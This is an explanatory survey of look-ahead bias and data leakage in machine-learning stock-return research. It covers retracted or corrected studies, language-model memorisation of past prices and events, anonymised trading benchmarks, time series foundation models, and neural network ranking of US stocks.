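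A researcher can catch many of these errors by altering all the data after some date, running the program again and checking whether any forecast up to that date changes. When Zhang and colleagues did this for ridge regression in 2024, the clean forecasts stayed the same and those made with centred windows changed a lot. Raising trading costs is a much worse check. At 50 basis points, ridge regression's Sharpe ratio in the US fell to −2.43 in the clean test but stayed above 14 with either of the two serious errors.

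Some of this checking can be automated. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which tests AI agents that find their own data and build trading strategies, uses ordinary programs to inspect each agent's data and backtest, and fails any run that uses information before it was available. But altering later prices won't reveal that a database contains revised accounts or only surviving companies. To detect these problems, a researcher has to know how the supplier compiled the data.

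### Errors in leading journals

Leakage has produced results plausible enough to pass peer review. One disputed case is *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023), in which van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira trained a random forest to forecast company earnings. They treated the gap between analysts' forecasts and the model's as a predictable error by the analysts, and built a strategy that traded against it. The strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that known risk factors do not explain, was 1.54% a month, or more than 18% a year.

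Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute the result to look-ahead bias. The alpha disappeared when they removed the bias, and it did not return when they tried other machine-learning models or combinations of them. Linear models forecast earnings just as accurately and led to higher trading profits. The original *t*-statistic was 5.84, far above the usual threshold of about 2, but a significance test only assesses whether chance could explain a result, so it cannot detect an error that raises returns month after month.

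Van Binsbergen and his co-authors posted a corrigendum in January 2025, and *Expectations Matter*, a later study of earnings forecasts, cites it. About 80% of the machine forecasts in that study failed to beat the analysts, but the most accurate one consistently beat them. It therefore seems possible for machines to forecast earnings better than analysts, though this does not guarantee a trading profit, since share prices may already reflect the analysts' errors.

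The second case comes from a single line of code. DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and fund characteristics help to select mutual funds*, used 17 characteristics of US mutual funds, such as past performance, to forecast each fund's alpha. Each year they bought the tenth of funds with the highest forecasts. From 1991 to 2020, these portfolios had annual alphas after costs of 2.36% with boosted trees and 2.69% with random forests. The alphas from two linear methods, 1.09% and 1.21%, were not statistically significant. The paper tested neural networks only as a robustness check, and they did worse than the tree methods.

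The original team's published code used the following month's returns instead of the current month's when it updated the weight of each fund in the portfolio. Fausch and colleagues found the error in 2025 using that code. *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds* (Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues, 2026) confirms it in a notice attached to the code.

For example, a portfolio might have half its money in each of two funds, one of which gains 10% the next month while the other loses 10%. The correct return is zero, but if the program first updates the weights with that month's returns, they become 55% and 45%, and the calculated return is 1%. This false gain roughly equals the variance of returns across the funds. If the funds' monthly returns typically differ from their average by 3.5 percentage points, the error is about 0.12 points a month, or around 1.4 a year.

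This requires no forecasting skill. Judging by the notice, the models chose the funds from past data, and the leak came afterwards, in the calculation of what the portfolio earned. IFA, an American adviser that sells portfolios of index funds, describes a broader error, in which the model chose February's funds after seeing February's returns. The same faulty line was in the code for the simple portfolios that held all funds, so comparing the models with those portfolios could not expose it. None of the ten robustness checks the original team reported revealed the problem either.

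The correction lowered the alpha by 1.37 percentage points for boosted trees and 1.42 for random forests, leaving about 0.99% and 1.27% a year. IFA gives *t*-statistics of 1.14 and 1.29 for these remaining alphas, so neither is statistically significant. Swedroe, in *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*, reports the same reductions and notes that the replication also found survivorship bias. According to IFA, the replication team considered that bias less important.

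Some of the original result survived. A long-short portfolio of funds still had a significant alpha of 3.05% a year with boosted trees, 3.00% with random forests and 3.58% with elastic net, a linear method. Almost all of it came from the bets against bad funds, so the forecasts may help an investor decide which funds to avoid. But investors cannot easily sell mutual funds short, which is why the original paper concentrated on portfolios that only buy. The linear method also had the highest alpha of the three, which weakens the claim that complex models are necessary.

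Santos and colleagues accept that the original alpha disappears, but say they can restore it by training on quarterly data, rebalancing every quarter and choosing the models' settings differently. Each change is reasonable in itself, but the team made them after learning that the first design had failed, and on the same history of fund returns, so the new result needs a test on other data. IFA found no independent replication of it. The team also stands by its other main conclusion, that machine learning identifies managers whose skill outweighs the disadvantages of a large fund.

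A result can survive the correction of a leak. Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni used neural networks to forecast excess bond returns, and later found that their forecasts relied on information that was not yet available. *Corrigendum: Bond Risk Premiums with Machine Learning* (Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues, 2021) reports a lower out-of-sample R² after the correction, but the forecasts remain statistically and economically significant.

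### Predictors chosen with hindsight

Even a backtest that uses only figures public at the time can depend on later knowledge. *Real Time ML* (2024) gives the example of asset growth. In 2008, Cooper, Gulen and Schill showed that companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have low returns afterwards. An investor in 1990 could have computed asset growth from published accounts, but had little reason to choose it from thousands of possible ratios. A study that includes it among its predictors for 1990 uses a discovery from the 2000s, and checking whether the forecasts change when later prices are altered would not reveal this.

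Much of the research on stock returns, including the study by Gu and colleagues, relies on predictors that other researchers had already published. In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested prediction without selecting from published predictors. They systematically combined items from financial statements to create more than 18,000 signals, trained boosted trees and neural networks on them, and formed long-short portfolios of stocks for 1987–2019.

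The table compares their results with those of Gu and colleagues for 1987–2016. Equal-weighted portfolios put the same amount in every stock, and value-weighted ones put more in larger companies. Returns are monthly and Sharpe ratios are annual, both before trading costs.

| Model and predictors | Equal-weighted return | Sharpe ratio | Value-weighted return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unselected signals | 0.95% | 1.02 | 0.40% | 0.30 |
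| Boosted trees, Gu and colleagues | 2.14% | 1.73 | 0.99% | 0.81 |
| Neural networks, unselected signals | 0.80–1.17% | 0.74–1.16 | 0.21–0.74% | 0.16–0.70 |
| Neural networks, Gu and colleagues | 3.33% | 2.45 | 2.26% | 1.35 |

The results without selection are positive but much weaker. The same kinds of model did better when Li and colleagues gave them a collection of published predictors, so poor programming does not explain the gap. With those predictors, their equal-weighted portfolios earned more than 3.5% a month, with Sharpe ratios between 2.21 and 2.81. With a second collection, boosted trees earned 5.14% a month, with a ratio of 3.64. In Lehigh University's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?*, co-author Xuemin Yan attributes the higher returns in earlier studies to look-ahead bias, but stresses that machine learning still made money.

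Hindsight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Published predictors also reflect economic reasoning, and a model has less noise to sort through when it starts with a hundred sensible ratios instead of 18,000 mostly useless ones. Li and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They built a long-short strategy from each signal, ranked the signals every year by the statistical strength of their past alphas, then bought the top tenth of the strategies and shorted the bottom tenth. This simple rule used only past data, yet it had Sharpe ratios of 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with value weights, well above those of the boosted trees. An investor at the time could therefore have found useful signals without knowing which ones would later be published.

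Tests using past returns gave similar results. Boosted trees with 119 separate monthly returns as predictors had an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.04, compared with 2.96 in an earlier study by Moritz and Zimmermann that used the past 24 monthly returns. Li and colleagues think an investor could plausibly have chosen those 24 months in real time, so at least part of this gap may come from better inputs rather than leakage.

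The returns from published predictors are thus probably higher than an investor could have earned, and those from 18,000 unselected signals may be lower than someone with sound economic judgment could have earned. Even the returns from unselected signals involve some hindsight, because Li and colleagues applied modern algorithms and computing power to the 1980s and 1990s, when few investors had either.

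## Testing models that have already seen the period

Dating every input correctly does not help if the model learned about the test period in its earlier training. A pretrained model is one already trained on a large, general collection of text or time series, and its training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Suppose a researcher uses a language model with a 2025 cutoff to forecast share prices in 2023. Even if the prompt contains only news from 2022, the model's weights reflect what people later wrote about 2023.

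*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might rate the article as optimistic, while one whose training data covered the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. The researcher wants the first model's answer but can observe only the second's, and if that answer is right, cannot tell whether it came from skill or memory. The problem affects a large body of research. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), which surveys more than fifty studies of language models in financial prediction and trading, describes the control of leakage as inconsistent.

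### Memory of prices, events and companies

The most direct test is to ask the model for the value of a series on a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023. They also showed it front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked when they appeared. The first column of results begins in January 1990, and the second runs from October 2023 to February 2025.

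| Question | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close: average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 close: direction of daily change correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Same, given the two previous closes: average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Same, given the two previous closes: direction correct | 80.8% | 54.4% |
| US unemployment rate: average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Headlines: month and year correct | 90.4% | 20.7% |

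With the two previous closes in the prompt, the average error is almost the same before and after the cutoff, because a no-change forecast is accurate to within about 1%. The difference appears in the hit rate, the share of days on which the model predicts the direction of the price change correctly. If forecasts and returns were jointly normal, a hit rate of 81% would imply a correlation of about 0.82, compared with 0.063 for the best network of Gu and colleagues on monthly stock returns.

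GPT-4o's recall was better for recent years and prominent companies. Its average error on the monthly change in US jobs was 66% for 1990–2023, but 0.00% for the last nine of those years. Backtests on large companies in recent years are therefore especially at risk of measuring recall rather than forecasting ability.

Memory of events is harder to detect, because it can influence a forecast without producing a number that can be checked. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In a second test, a model used candidates' biographies to pick the winners of very close US House elections with 70–80% accuracy, although researchers usually treat such results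 as unpredictable. These tests can prove that a leak exists but cannot rule one out, because a model that never mentions COVID-19 may still favour companies that later gained from remote work.

A model can also have learned in general which companies succeeded. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, call the influence of such general knowledge a distraction effect. The headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neutral, but a model that associates Google with success may classify it as good news.

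Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 to rate about 311,000 headlines from 2015 to 2022, and simulated buying stocks with good news and shorting those with bad news for one day. They then repeated the test with each company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah". Before the model's training cutoff in September 2021, trading on the anonymised headlines earned higher returns than trading on the originals, especially for large companies. Specific memory of the next day's return can only help, so they conclude that the model's general knowledge of the companies reduced returns by more than any such memory raised them. After the cutoff the difference was no longer statistically significant, although that period covered only 15 months.

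Memory can thus make a backtest look worse as well as better. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which a model forecasts worse when it has confident but false memories of nearby facts than when it has no memory of them. A poor backtest is therefore not evidence that a model has forgotten the period.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for dates before June 2024 and after July 2025, which fall on either side of each model's cutoff. The models could search for news and data, and were asked to rank similar companies by future return, predict how prices would react to announcements, and forecast figures in company accounts. Scores were higher before the cutoff in 25 of 27 comparisons across China, the United States and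 Hong Kong.

The largest gaps were for Chinese company accounts, where the score is roughly one minus the average relative error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.9997 before the cutoff, an error of 0.03%, and 0.5655 after it, an error of about 43%. Nobody forecasts unpublished accounts to within 0.03%, so the model must have memorized the figures or retrieved them with its search tools.

Liu and colleagues excluded a fourth task, setting share price targets, from this count because short-term price movements affect it strongly. Scores on that task were higher after the cutoff in seven of nine comparisons. With it included, scores were still lower after the cutoff in 27 of 36 comparisons. Sarkar and Vafa point out that some periods are easier to forecast than others, so the gap between scores before and after the cutoff is only a rough measure of memory.

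The ranking task matters most for investors. A random ranking would score about 0.42 by the benchmark's formula. In the US, the three models scored 0.52 to 0.68 before the cutoff and 0.45 to 0.51 after it. On live forecasts, recorded before anyone knew the outcome, they scored 0.42 to 0.45, which is little better than chance.

Even when the test period falls after the model's training cutoff, a search tool can return pages that reveal the outcome. For US forecasts in matched one-week periods, the average gap between backtest and live scores was 0.120 with ordinary search. Rejecting pages published after the forecast date reduced the gap to 0.062. Some of the remaining gap may come from pages that publishers updated without changing the displayed date. When a second language model also screened the content, the gap fell to 0.029.

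The small final gap is encouraging, but one week is little evidence. The scores for reactions to announcements also look too high, at 0.58 to 0.68 even on live forecasts. Under the published formula, a forecaster with well-calibrated probabilities would have to get the direction right about 90% of the time to score that well, which is not credible for share prices. An unusual week or a scoring problem is a more likely explanation than forecasting skill.

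### Remedies and their weaknesses

Telling a model to ignore later information does not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. It was right only 40% of the time for the few quarters after its actual training cutoff.

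Testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff removes the leak from pretraining but leaves little data. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years of results to be two standard errors from zero. Developers usually replace a language model well before then. Liu and colleagues chose older models so that all of them would share a period of known outcomes after their cutoffs, but those models' scores may not apply to newer ones.

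A short test after the cutoff also cannot validate a longer backtest from before it. Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2 over the ten years before the cutoff and 1 over the six months after it. The standard error of the second figure is about 1.4, so the results are compatible with both lasting skill and no skill.

Hiding names and dates allows longer tests, but models can often infer what is missing. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from sections of earnings calls, and a model still identified 70% of the companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also removed numbers, places and dates from chief executives' opening statements. GPT-4o identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's. It also identified a 2018 call by the furniture company Ethan Allen from remarks about production delays, a large order and a retail network. Removing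 more detail makes identification harder but may also remove information needed for a good forecast.

Instead of trying to prevent the leak, a researcher can test for it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model whether a past outcome was up or down and measures how likely it is to recall the answer. A regression then checks whether the forecasts are more closely related to outcomes when recall is likely:

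outcome = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall) + error

A positive d suggests that memory contributes to the forecasts. But the test depends on the recall question drawing out what the model has memorized, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that a different prompt may reveal memorization the first one missed.

The cleanest remedy is to train a separate model for each date, using only text written before it. Several research groups now do this, and *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) cites DatedGPT and similar projects. These models are much smaller than the leading ones because training a large model for every year would be very expensive. The DatedGPT models have about one billion weights each, while the largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, has 70 billion. If a small model extracts nothing useful from old news, the news may contain no signal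 or the model may be too weak to detect it.

Old text can also leak information about the future if a developer selects it with hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa describe a training collection limited to news about companies that survived. Even if every article dated from before 2010, a model trained on them would learn that struggling companies usually recover.

### Trading Chinese stocks with identities hidden

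A model is less able to identify companies and dates from numbers than from text. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on trading CSI 300 stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. The models received only prices, trading volumes and indicators computed from them. Codes such as "asset_0006" replaced the company names, and day numbers replaced the dates. Each model started with one million yuan, could not sell short, and paid 5 basis points to buy and 15 to sell.

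To check the disguise, Zhu and colleagues asked ten language models to identify the stock and date in 200 samples. The best model named the right stock within five guesses in 10.2% of samples. No model identified both the stock within five guesses and the date within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of samples. This is much better protection than Lopez-Lira and colleagues found with earnings calls. However, the check used isolated samples, while a trading model follows the market for more than two years and might recognise an unusual episode such as the autumn of 2024, when the index rose 24% in about two months.

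Memory affected how the models traded when they could see names. Step-3.5-Flash placed orders when given real stock codes and no market data, but stayed in cash when the codes were disguised. Its stated reasons for trades also changed, from phrases like "liquor leader" to past returns and volatility.

The effect on returns was less clear. In ten periods of about 43 trading days, the median returns of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 were 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points higher with identities visible, while Step-3.5-Flash did slightly better with them hidden.

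In the main test, run entirely with identities hidden, the index returned 36.9%. Five of the ten models beat it. The table shows, for five of the ten models, the total return from the median run and the average contribution across runs of each of three sources of return. "Market" is the return common to all the stocks, "style" comes from favouring characteristics such as high past returns, and "selection" is the rest.

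| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3% | 23.6% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection return, and it was close to zero. The models that beat the index did so mainly by holding kinds of stocks that rose during the period. Trading costs may explain part of the worst results. Gemini 3.1 Pro traded about 100 times its portfolio's value each year, which would cost around 10% a year at the stated rates.

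The contributions seem to be sums of daily returns, so they should not exactly match the compounded totals. For GPT-5.5, though, the mismatch is too large for this alone to explain. A compounded return of 61% should correspond to a sum of a little over 50%, but its contributions add up to 37%. Its runs probably ended with very different returns, so a different set of runs could easily change the ranking.

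All the models also traded through the same 27 months in one market. The winner, Qwen3.6-Plus, had an annual information ratio of 0.48 relative to the index. Over 2.2 years, that is only about 0.7 standard errors from zero, so even its lead could be luck.

Much smaller models trained on data up to 2022 did at least as well. Of 18 models that used nine price and volume indicators, 14 beat the index. The best, a recurrent network called SFM, returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, while no language model had a ratio above 1.15. These models could not have memorized the test period, but picking the best of 18 favours a lucky result.

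### Foundation models for time series

A time series foundation model is a network pretrained on many kinds of series, such as electricity use, traffic and sales. Given the recent history of a new series, it can use patterns learned from the others to forecast what comes next. Its weights stay fixed, as a language model's do when it continues a text it has never seen.

Chronos, from Amazon, turns this into a language problem, as Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, explain:

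1. Divide every value in the history by the average absolute value. If daily returns average 1% in size, a return of 2% becomes 2.
2. Assign each result to one of a fixed set of intervals, which act like the words of a vocabulary.
3. Have a transformer estimate the probability of each interval coming next.
4. Draw many values from those probabilities, average them, and multiply by the original scale to get the forecast.

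Google's TimesFM skips the vocabulary. It cuts the history into short blocks of consecutive values and forecasts the next block directly as numbers.

Rahimikia and colleagues tested these models on next-day excess returns of US stocks from 2001 to 2023. They used the models as released, fine-tuned them (trained them further) on stock returns, and trained the same designs from scratch on financial data, with a new model for each year. They compared the results mainly with those of CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. Each day they formed an equal-weighted long-short portfolio from the top and bottom tenths of stocks. The table shows annual results before costs when each forecast used the previous 512 trading days.

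| Model | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 46.98% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as released | 20.17% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | near 0% | at most 0.07 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch | 36.84% | 5.42 |

The released version of Chronos had an R² of −1.37%, measured against a forecast of zero, compared with −0.03% for CatBoost. With only five days of history, Chronos had an R² of −46.86%. Weekly cycles and steady trends help forecast electricity use, but daily returns contain little of either, and a model that extends such patterns anyway adds error.

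Fine-tuning reduced Chronos's squared errors for three of the four history lengths tested, but it almost eliminated the portfolio's profit, which depends only on how the forecasts rank the stocks. Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings unchanged, so more careful fine-tuning might do better.

The released models may also have an unfair advantage, since their pretraining data may overlap with the test period. Even a model that never saw a particular stock may have seen an index that fell with it in 2008. Training from scratch each year on only earlier data avoids this problem, and Chronos still did much better when trained this way than as released.

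More varied training data improved results further. A small version of TimesFM, trained on stock returns from around the world and on company characteristics, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's. Adding artificial series to the financial training data gave similar gains, so some of the benefit appears to come from the amount and variety of the data rather than its financial content. These ratios assume no trading costs, although the portfolio changes every day. At a cost of 40 basis points, every model in the cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio.

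Pretrained models look better when compared with networks trained on a single stock. They came first in eight of ten tasks in the comparison by Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, where each competing network learned from only one company's returns. CatBoost, by contrast, learned from thousands of stocks at once. A pretrained model may therefore be a reasonable choice when data are scarce, but it still has to beat a forecast of zero. Few did so convincingly in Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin's comparison, and none did in Upadhyay's.

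## Ranking individual stocks: what neural networks have achieved

The best published results for neural forecasts come from ranking thousands of stocks every month. Most of this research follows the design of Gu and colleagues, whose study appeared as a working paper in 2018 and in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2020. They ran thirteen forecasting methods on the same US stocks, with the same predictors and test period, so their results are easy to compare.

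### Thirteen methods on the same stocks

Their 920 predictors start from 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size, past returns and valuation ratios. Every month they ranked all stocks on each characteristic and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1, so that a few extreme values could not dominate. They also multiplied each characteristic by eight measures of the market and the economy, such as the Treasury bill rate, so that its effect could change with conditions. The characteristics and these products make 94 × 9 = 846 predictors, and 74 industry indicators bring the total to 920.

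The three-layer network has 32, 16 and 8 neurons in its hidden layers and 30,145 weights, nearly all of them between the predictors and the first layer. Besides early stopping and averaging over random starts, Gu and colleagues restrained it by adding a penalty to the training error:

training objective = average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

A weight then moves away from zero only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. They chose the penalty's strength, λ, using the validation data.

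The table shows results for 1987–2016. The Sharpe ratios are annual and before costs. They are for a portfolio that buys the top tenth of stocks and shorts the bottom tenth, with stocks weighted by company size.

| Method | R², all stocks | R², 1,000 largest | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 3 predictors | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.61 |
| Linear regression, all predictors | −3.46% | −11.28% | not reported |
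| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.88 |
| Curves without interactions | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.52% | 0.81 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.49% | 1.17 |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.70% | 1.20 |
| Network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39% | 0.67% | 1.35 |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36% | 0.64% | 1.15 |

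Ordinary regression on all the predictors did far worse than a forecast of zero because it fitted noise. A regression on just company size, the past year's return and the ratio of book value to market value did much better. Principal components regression also kept its R² positive by first condensing the predictors into a few dozen weighted averages.

The four-layer network produced the best portfolio. With the same amount invested in every stock, its Sharpe ratio was 2.45, against 0.83 for the three-predictor regression. Much of the network's result came from tiny companies, and its ratio fell to 1.69 when Gu and colleagues excluded stocks below the 20th percentile of New York Stock Exchange companies by size.

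An investor in 1987 could not have known that four layers would give the best portfolio. If she had used the method with the highest validation R² each year, she would have picked the four-layer network only once in thirty years. Her Sharpe ratio would still have been 1.23 with size weights and 2.42 with equal weights, so choosing the number of layers in hindsight explains little of the result.

More than half of the profit comes from the stocks with the most extreme forecasts. In the size-weighted portfolios, the tenth of stocks with the lowest forecasts lost 0.52% a month, while the next-lowest tenth gained 0.33%. The tenth with the highest forecasts gained 1.75%, and the next-highest tenth gained 1.26%.

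The R² figures are harder to interpret because, as with the index, a constant forecast can beat a forecast of zero. A constant forecast of 0.6% a month, roughly what the S&P 500 earned above Treasury bills in those years, would have an R² of about 0.36% on stocks with a monthly volatility of 10%. That could account for a good part of the 0.70% for the largest stocks. It cannot explain the long-short returns, since a constant forecast gives no reason to buy one stock and short another.

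The differences between the methods are also less clear in statistical tests than in the table. On a Diebold-Mariano test, the three-layer network scored 2.13 against the three-predictor regression. This exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 but not the 2.64 that Gu and colleagues set to allow for twelve comparisons. The network scored only 1.19 against principal components regression and 0.37 against the random forest.

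The evidence that three layers are better than five is weaker still, with a score of 0.92. Gu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of deeper networks to limited data and a weak signal, but the two extra layers add only 40 weights, so a greater capacity to fit noise is not an obvious cause. One possible cause is that their networks narrow with depth, so everything extracted from 920 predictors has to pass through the two neurons of the fifth layer. Another is that deep networks are harder to train. For annual returns, four layers did best, with an R² of 3.60% against 3.40% for three.

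### Interactions and the predictors that matter

The advantage of trees and networks seems to come partly from interactions, in which one predictor changes the effect of another. One of the thirteen methods could fit a curve to each predictor but allowed no interactions, and its R² was only 0.19%. Methods that allowed them reached 0.33% to 0.40%. When Gu and colleagues used artificial data, linear methods did best if the predictors' effects simply added up, and trees and networks did best if the data included nonlinear effects and interactions.

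Short-term reversal and company size are an example of an interaction. Stocks that rose last month tend to do worse than others in the next one. In the three-layer network, this effect is strongest among small companies, where the forecast falls almost linearly as last month's return rises. Among large companies it appears mainly after gains, so the network lowers its forecast for a large stock that rose but barely raises it for one that fell.

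Gu and colleagues measured a predictor's importance by setting it to zero for every stock and recording how far R² fell. In the three-layer network, last month's return and company size mattered most, followed by volatility, the highest recent daily return and the change in momentum. All the methods gave broadly similar rankings, with price trends, ease of trading and risk ahead of most accounting figures. Five random predictors added as a check were among the least important.

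Which predictors matter most depends on the forecast horizon. Many accounting figures are updated only once a year, which may be why they add little to a monthly forecast. For annual returns, price trends became less important than liquidity and risk. Using a model that relies on last month's prices also requires frequent trading, and the trading costs reduce returns.

### Why shrinking beats selecting when signals are weak

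The elastic net did worse than a regression on three well-known predictors, even though it could choose from all 920. It combines a ridge penalty on squared weights, which shrinks every weight but drops none, with a lasso penalty on absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In the first ten years of the test, the elastic net usually kept fewer than five predictors.

A simple calculation shows why dropping predictors can be costly. Suppose a regression has many uncorrelated predictors, each with a small true effect, and the noise in each estimated effect has nine times the variance of the true effects. The best forecast then multiplies every estimate by the same factor:

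signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

Ridge regression does this, and gains a little from each predictor. The lasso instead subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each estimate and sets to zero any estimate smaller than that amount. The estimates it keeps are mostly the ones with the largest noise. If effects and noise are normally distributed, the lasso achieves only about 2% of ridge's improvement over a forecast of zero, even with the best possible cutoff. The lasso does better when a few predictors have large effects and the rest have none.

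Return prediction seems closer to the first case. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty, because the weights start near zero and training ends before they grow large. This may have helped the networks use many weak predictors, even though Gu and colleagues also trained them with a lasso-type penalty.

### Training for a portfolio instead of a forecast

A network that minimises squared forecast errors spends most of its effort on a quantity dominated by unforeseeable news. Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2020), in *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, used a condition from financial theory as the training objective instead. If no trade offers a riskless profit, there should be a portfolio with return F such that every stock's excess return R satisfies:

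average of (1 − F) × R = 0

Rearranging this makes the average of R equal to the average of F × R. A stock can therefore earn a high average return only if it tends to do well when the portfolio does well. The portfolio that meets this condition for all stocks also has the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. Chen and colleagues looked for it with three kinds of network:

1. An LSTM condenses 178 economic and market series into four numbers that describe the state of the economy.
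2. A feedforward network uses these numbers and 46 company characteristics to set each stock's weight in the portfolio.
3. An adversarial network, trained to make the feedforward network fail, searches for combinations of stocks that violate the condition most.

The feedforward network then adjusts its weights to reduce those violations. Chen and colleagues trained on data from 1967–1986, validated on 1987–1991 and tested on 1992–2016, using about 10,000 stocks with complete data. The annual Sharpe ratio in the test period was 2.6, compared with 1.5 for a network trained to forecast returns, as in Gu and colleagues' study.

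With the new objective, a linear version of the model reached a ratio of 1.7, slightly better than a neural network with a less suitable objective. Removing the adversarial network lowered the full model's ratio by about 20%, and removing the economic data lowered it by about 10%. Every model performed far worse when Chen and colleagues fed in the 178 series directly, without the LSTM.

The model had a Sharpe ratio of 9.3 on its training data, more than three times its ratio on the test data. But Chen and colleagues fitted the weights to data that ended in 1986 and still used them for 2016, and refitting them on more recent data brought only minor improvements. This is some evidence that the relationship between company characteristics and returns does not change too quickly to learn.

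### Price charts as images

In *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2020) trained a convolutional network on images of charts showing each stock's daily prices, moving average and trading volume. The network estimated the probability that the stock would rise, without using any company characteristics.

According to BSIC, a student investment club at Bocconi University, the network trained on data from 1993–2000 and made forecasts for 2001–2019. Before costs, equal-weighted weekly long-short portfolios had annual Sharpe ratios of 7.2 with five-day charts, 6.8 with twenty-day charts and 4.9 with sixty-day charts.

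These ratios are far above anything that Gu and colleagues reported, but trading equal amounts of every stock each week is a very favourable setting for a backtest. CXO Advisory, a website that summarises investment research, reports that a simple strategy of betting on weekly reversals had a ratio of 1.3 when stocks were weighted equally and only 0.3 when they were weighted by size. Short-lived price patterns are thus much easier to find in small stocks. LeCompte's *Machine-assisted Stock Price Pattern Analysis* reports that the best ratio from the chart images fell to 2.5 with monthly trading. Chicago Booth's *Why AI May Be Your Best Strategist* also notes that the effect fades as the holding period lengthens.

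Closing prices can also make a stock appear to reverse when its value hasn't changed. Some closing trades are at the lower price that buyers offer and others at the higher price that sellers ask. A stock whose last trade was at the lower price seems to have fallen, and then seems to recover when a later close is at the higher price. CXO Advisory reports that the results held up when Jiang and colleagues waited a week between making the forecasts and forming the portfolios, so this effect is probably not the main explanation.

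Images may help more because of how they scale prices than because the network processes them visually. A chart puts every stock on the same vertical scale, whether it trades at $5 or $500, and CXO Advisory identifies this as a key part of the method's accuracy. The scale depends only on prices already in the chart, so it does not leak future information. A network given numbers scaled the same way might do about as well.

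Jiang and colleagues also found that patterns learned from US stocks predicted returns equally well in other countries, and that patterns learned from daily data worked on monthly data. A model that had only memorised the noise in one set of US prices would be unlikely to produce these results.

### Letting stocks inform one another

In all the methods so far, the forecast for a stock depends on its own characteristics and on general market conditions. Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models*, used a transformer so that the characteristics of other stocks could affect it too. The simplest version of their model sets the portfolio's position in every stock as follows:

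positions = A × (X × λ), with A = X × W × Xᵀ

X is a table with a row for each stock and a column for each characteristic, and Xᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying X by the weights λ gives each stock a preliminary score. A contains a number for the similarity of each pair of stocks, and W determines which similarities count. To get the position in a stock, the model multiplies every stock's preliminary score by its similarity to that stock and adds up the results. If a company's valuation ratio is a noisy guide to its future return, using the ratios of similar companies as well can improve the prediction.

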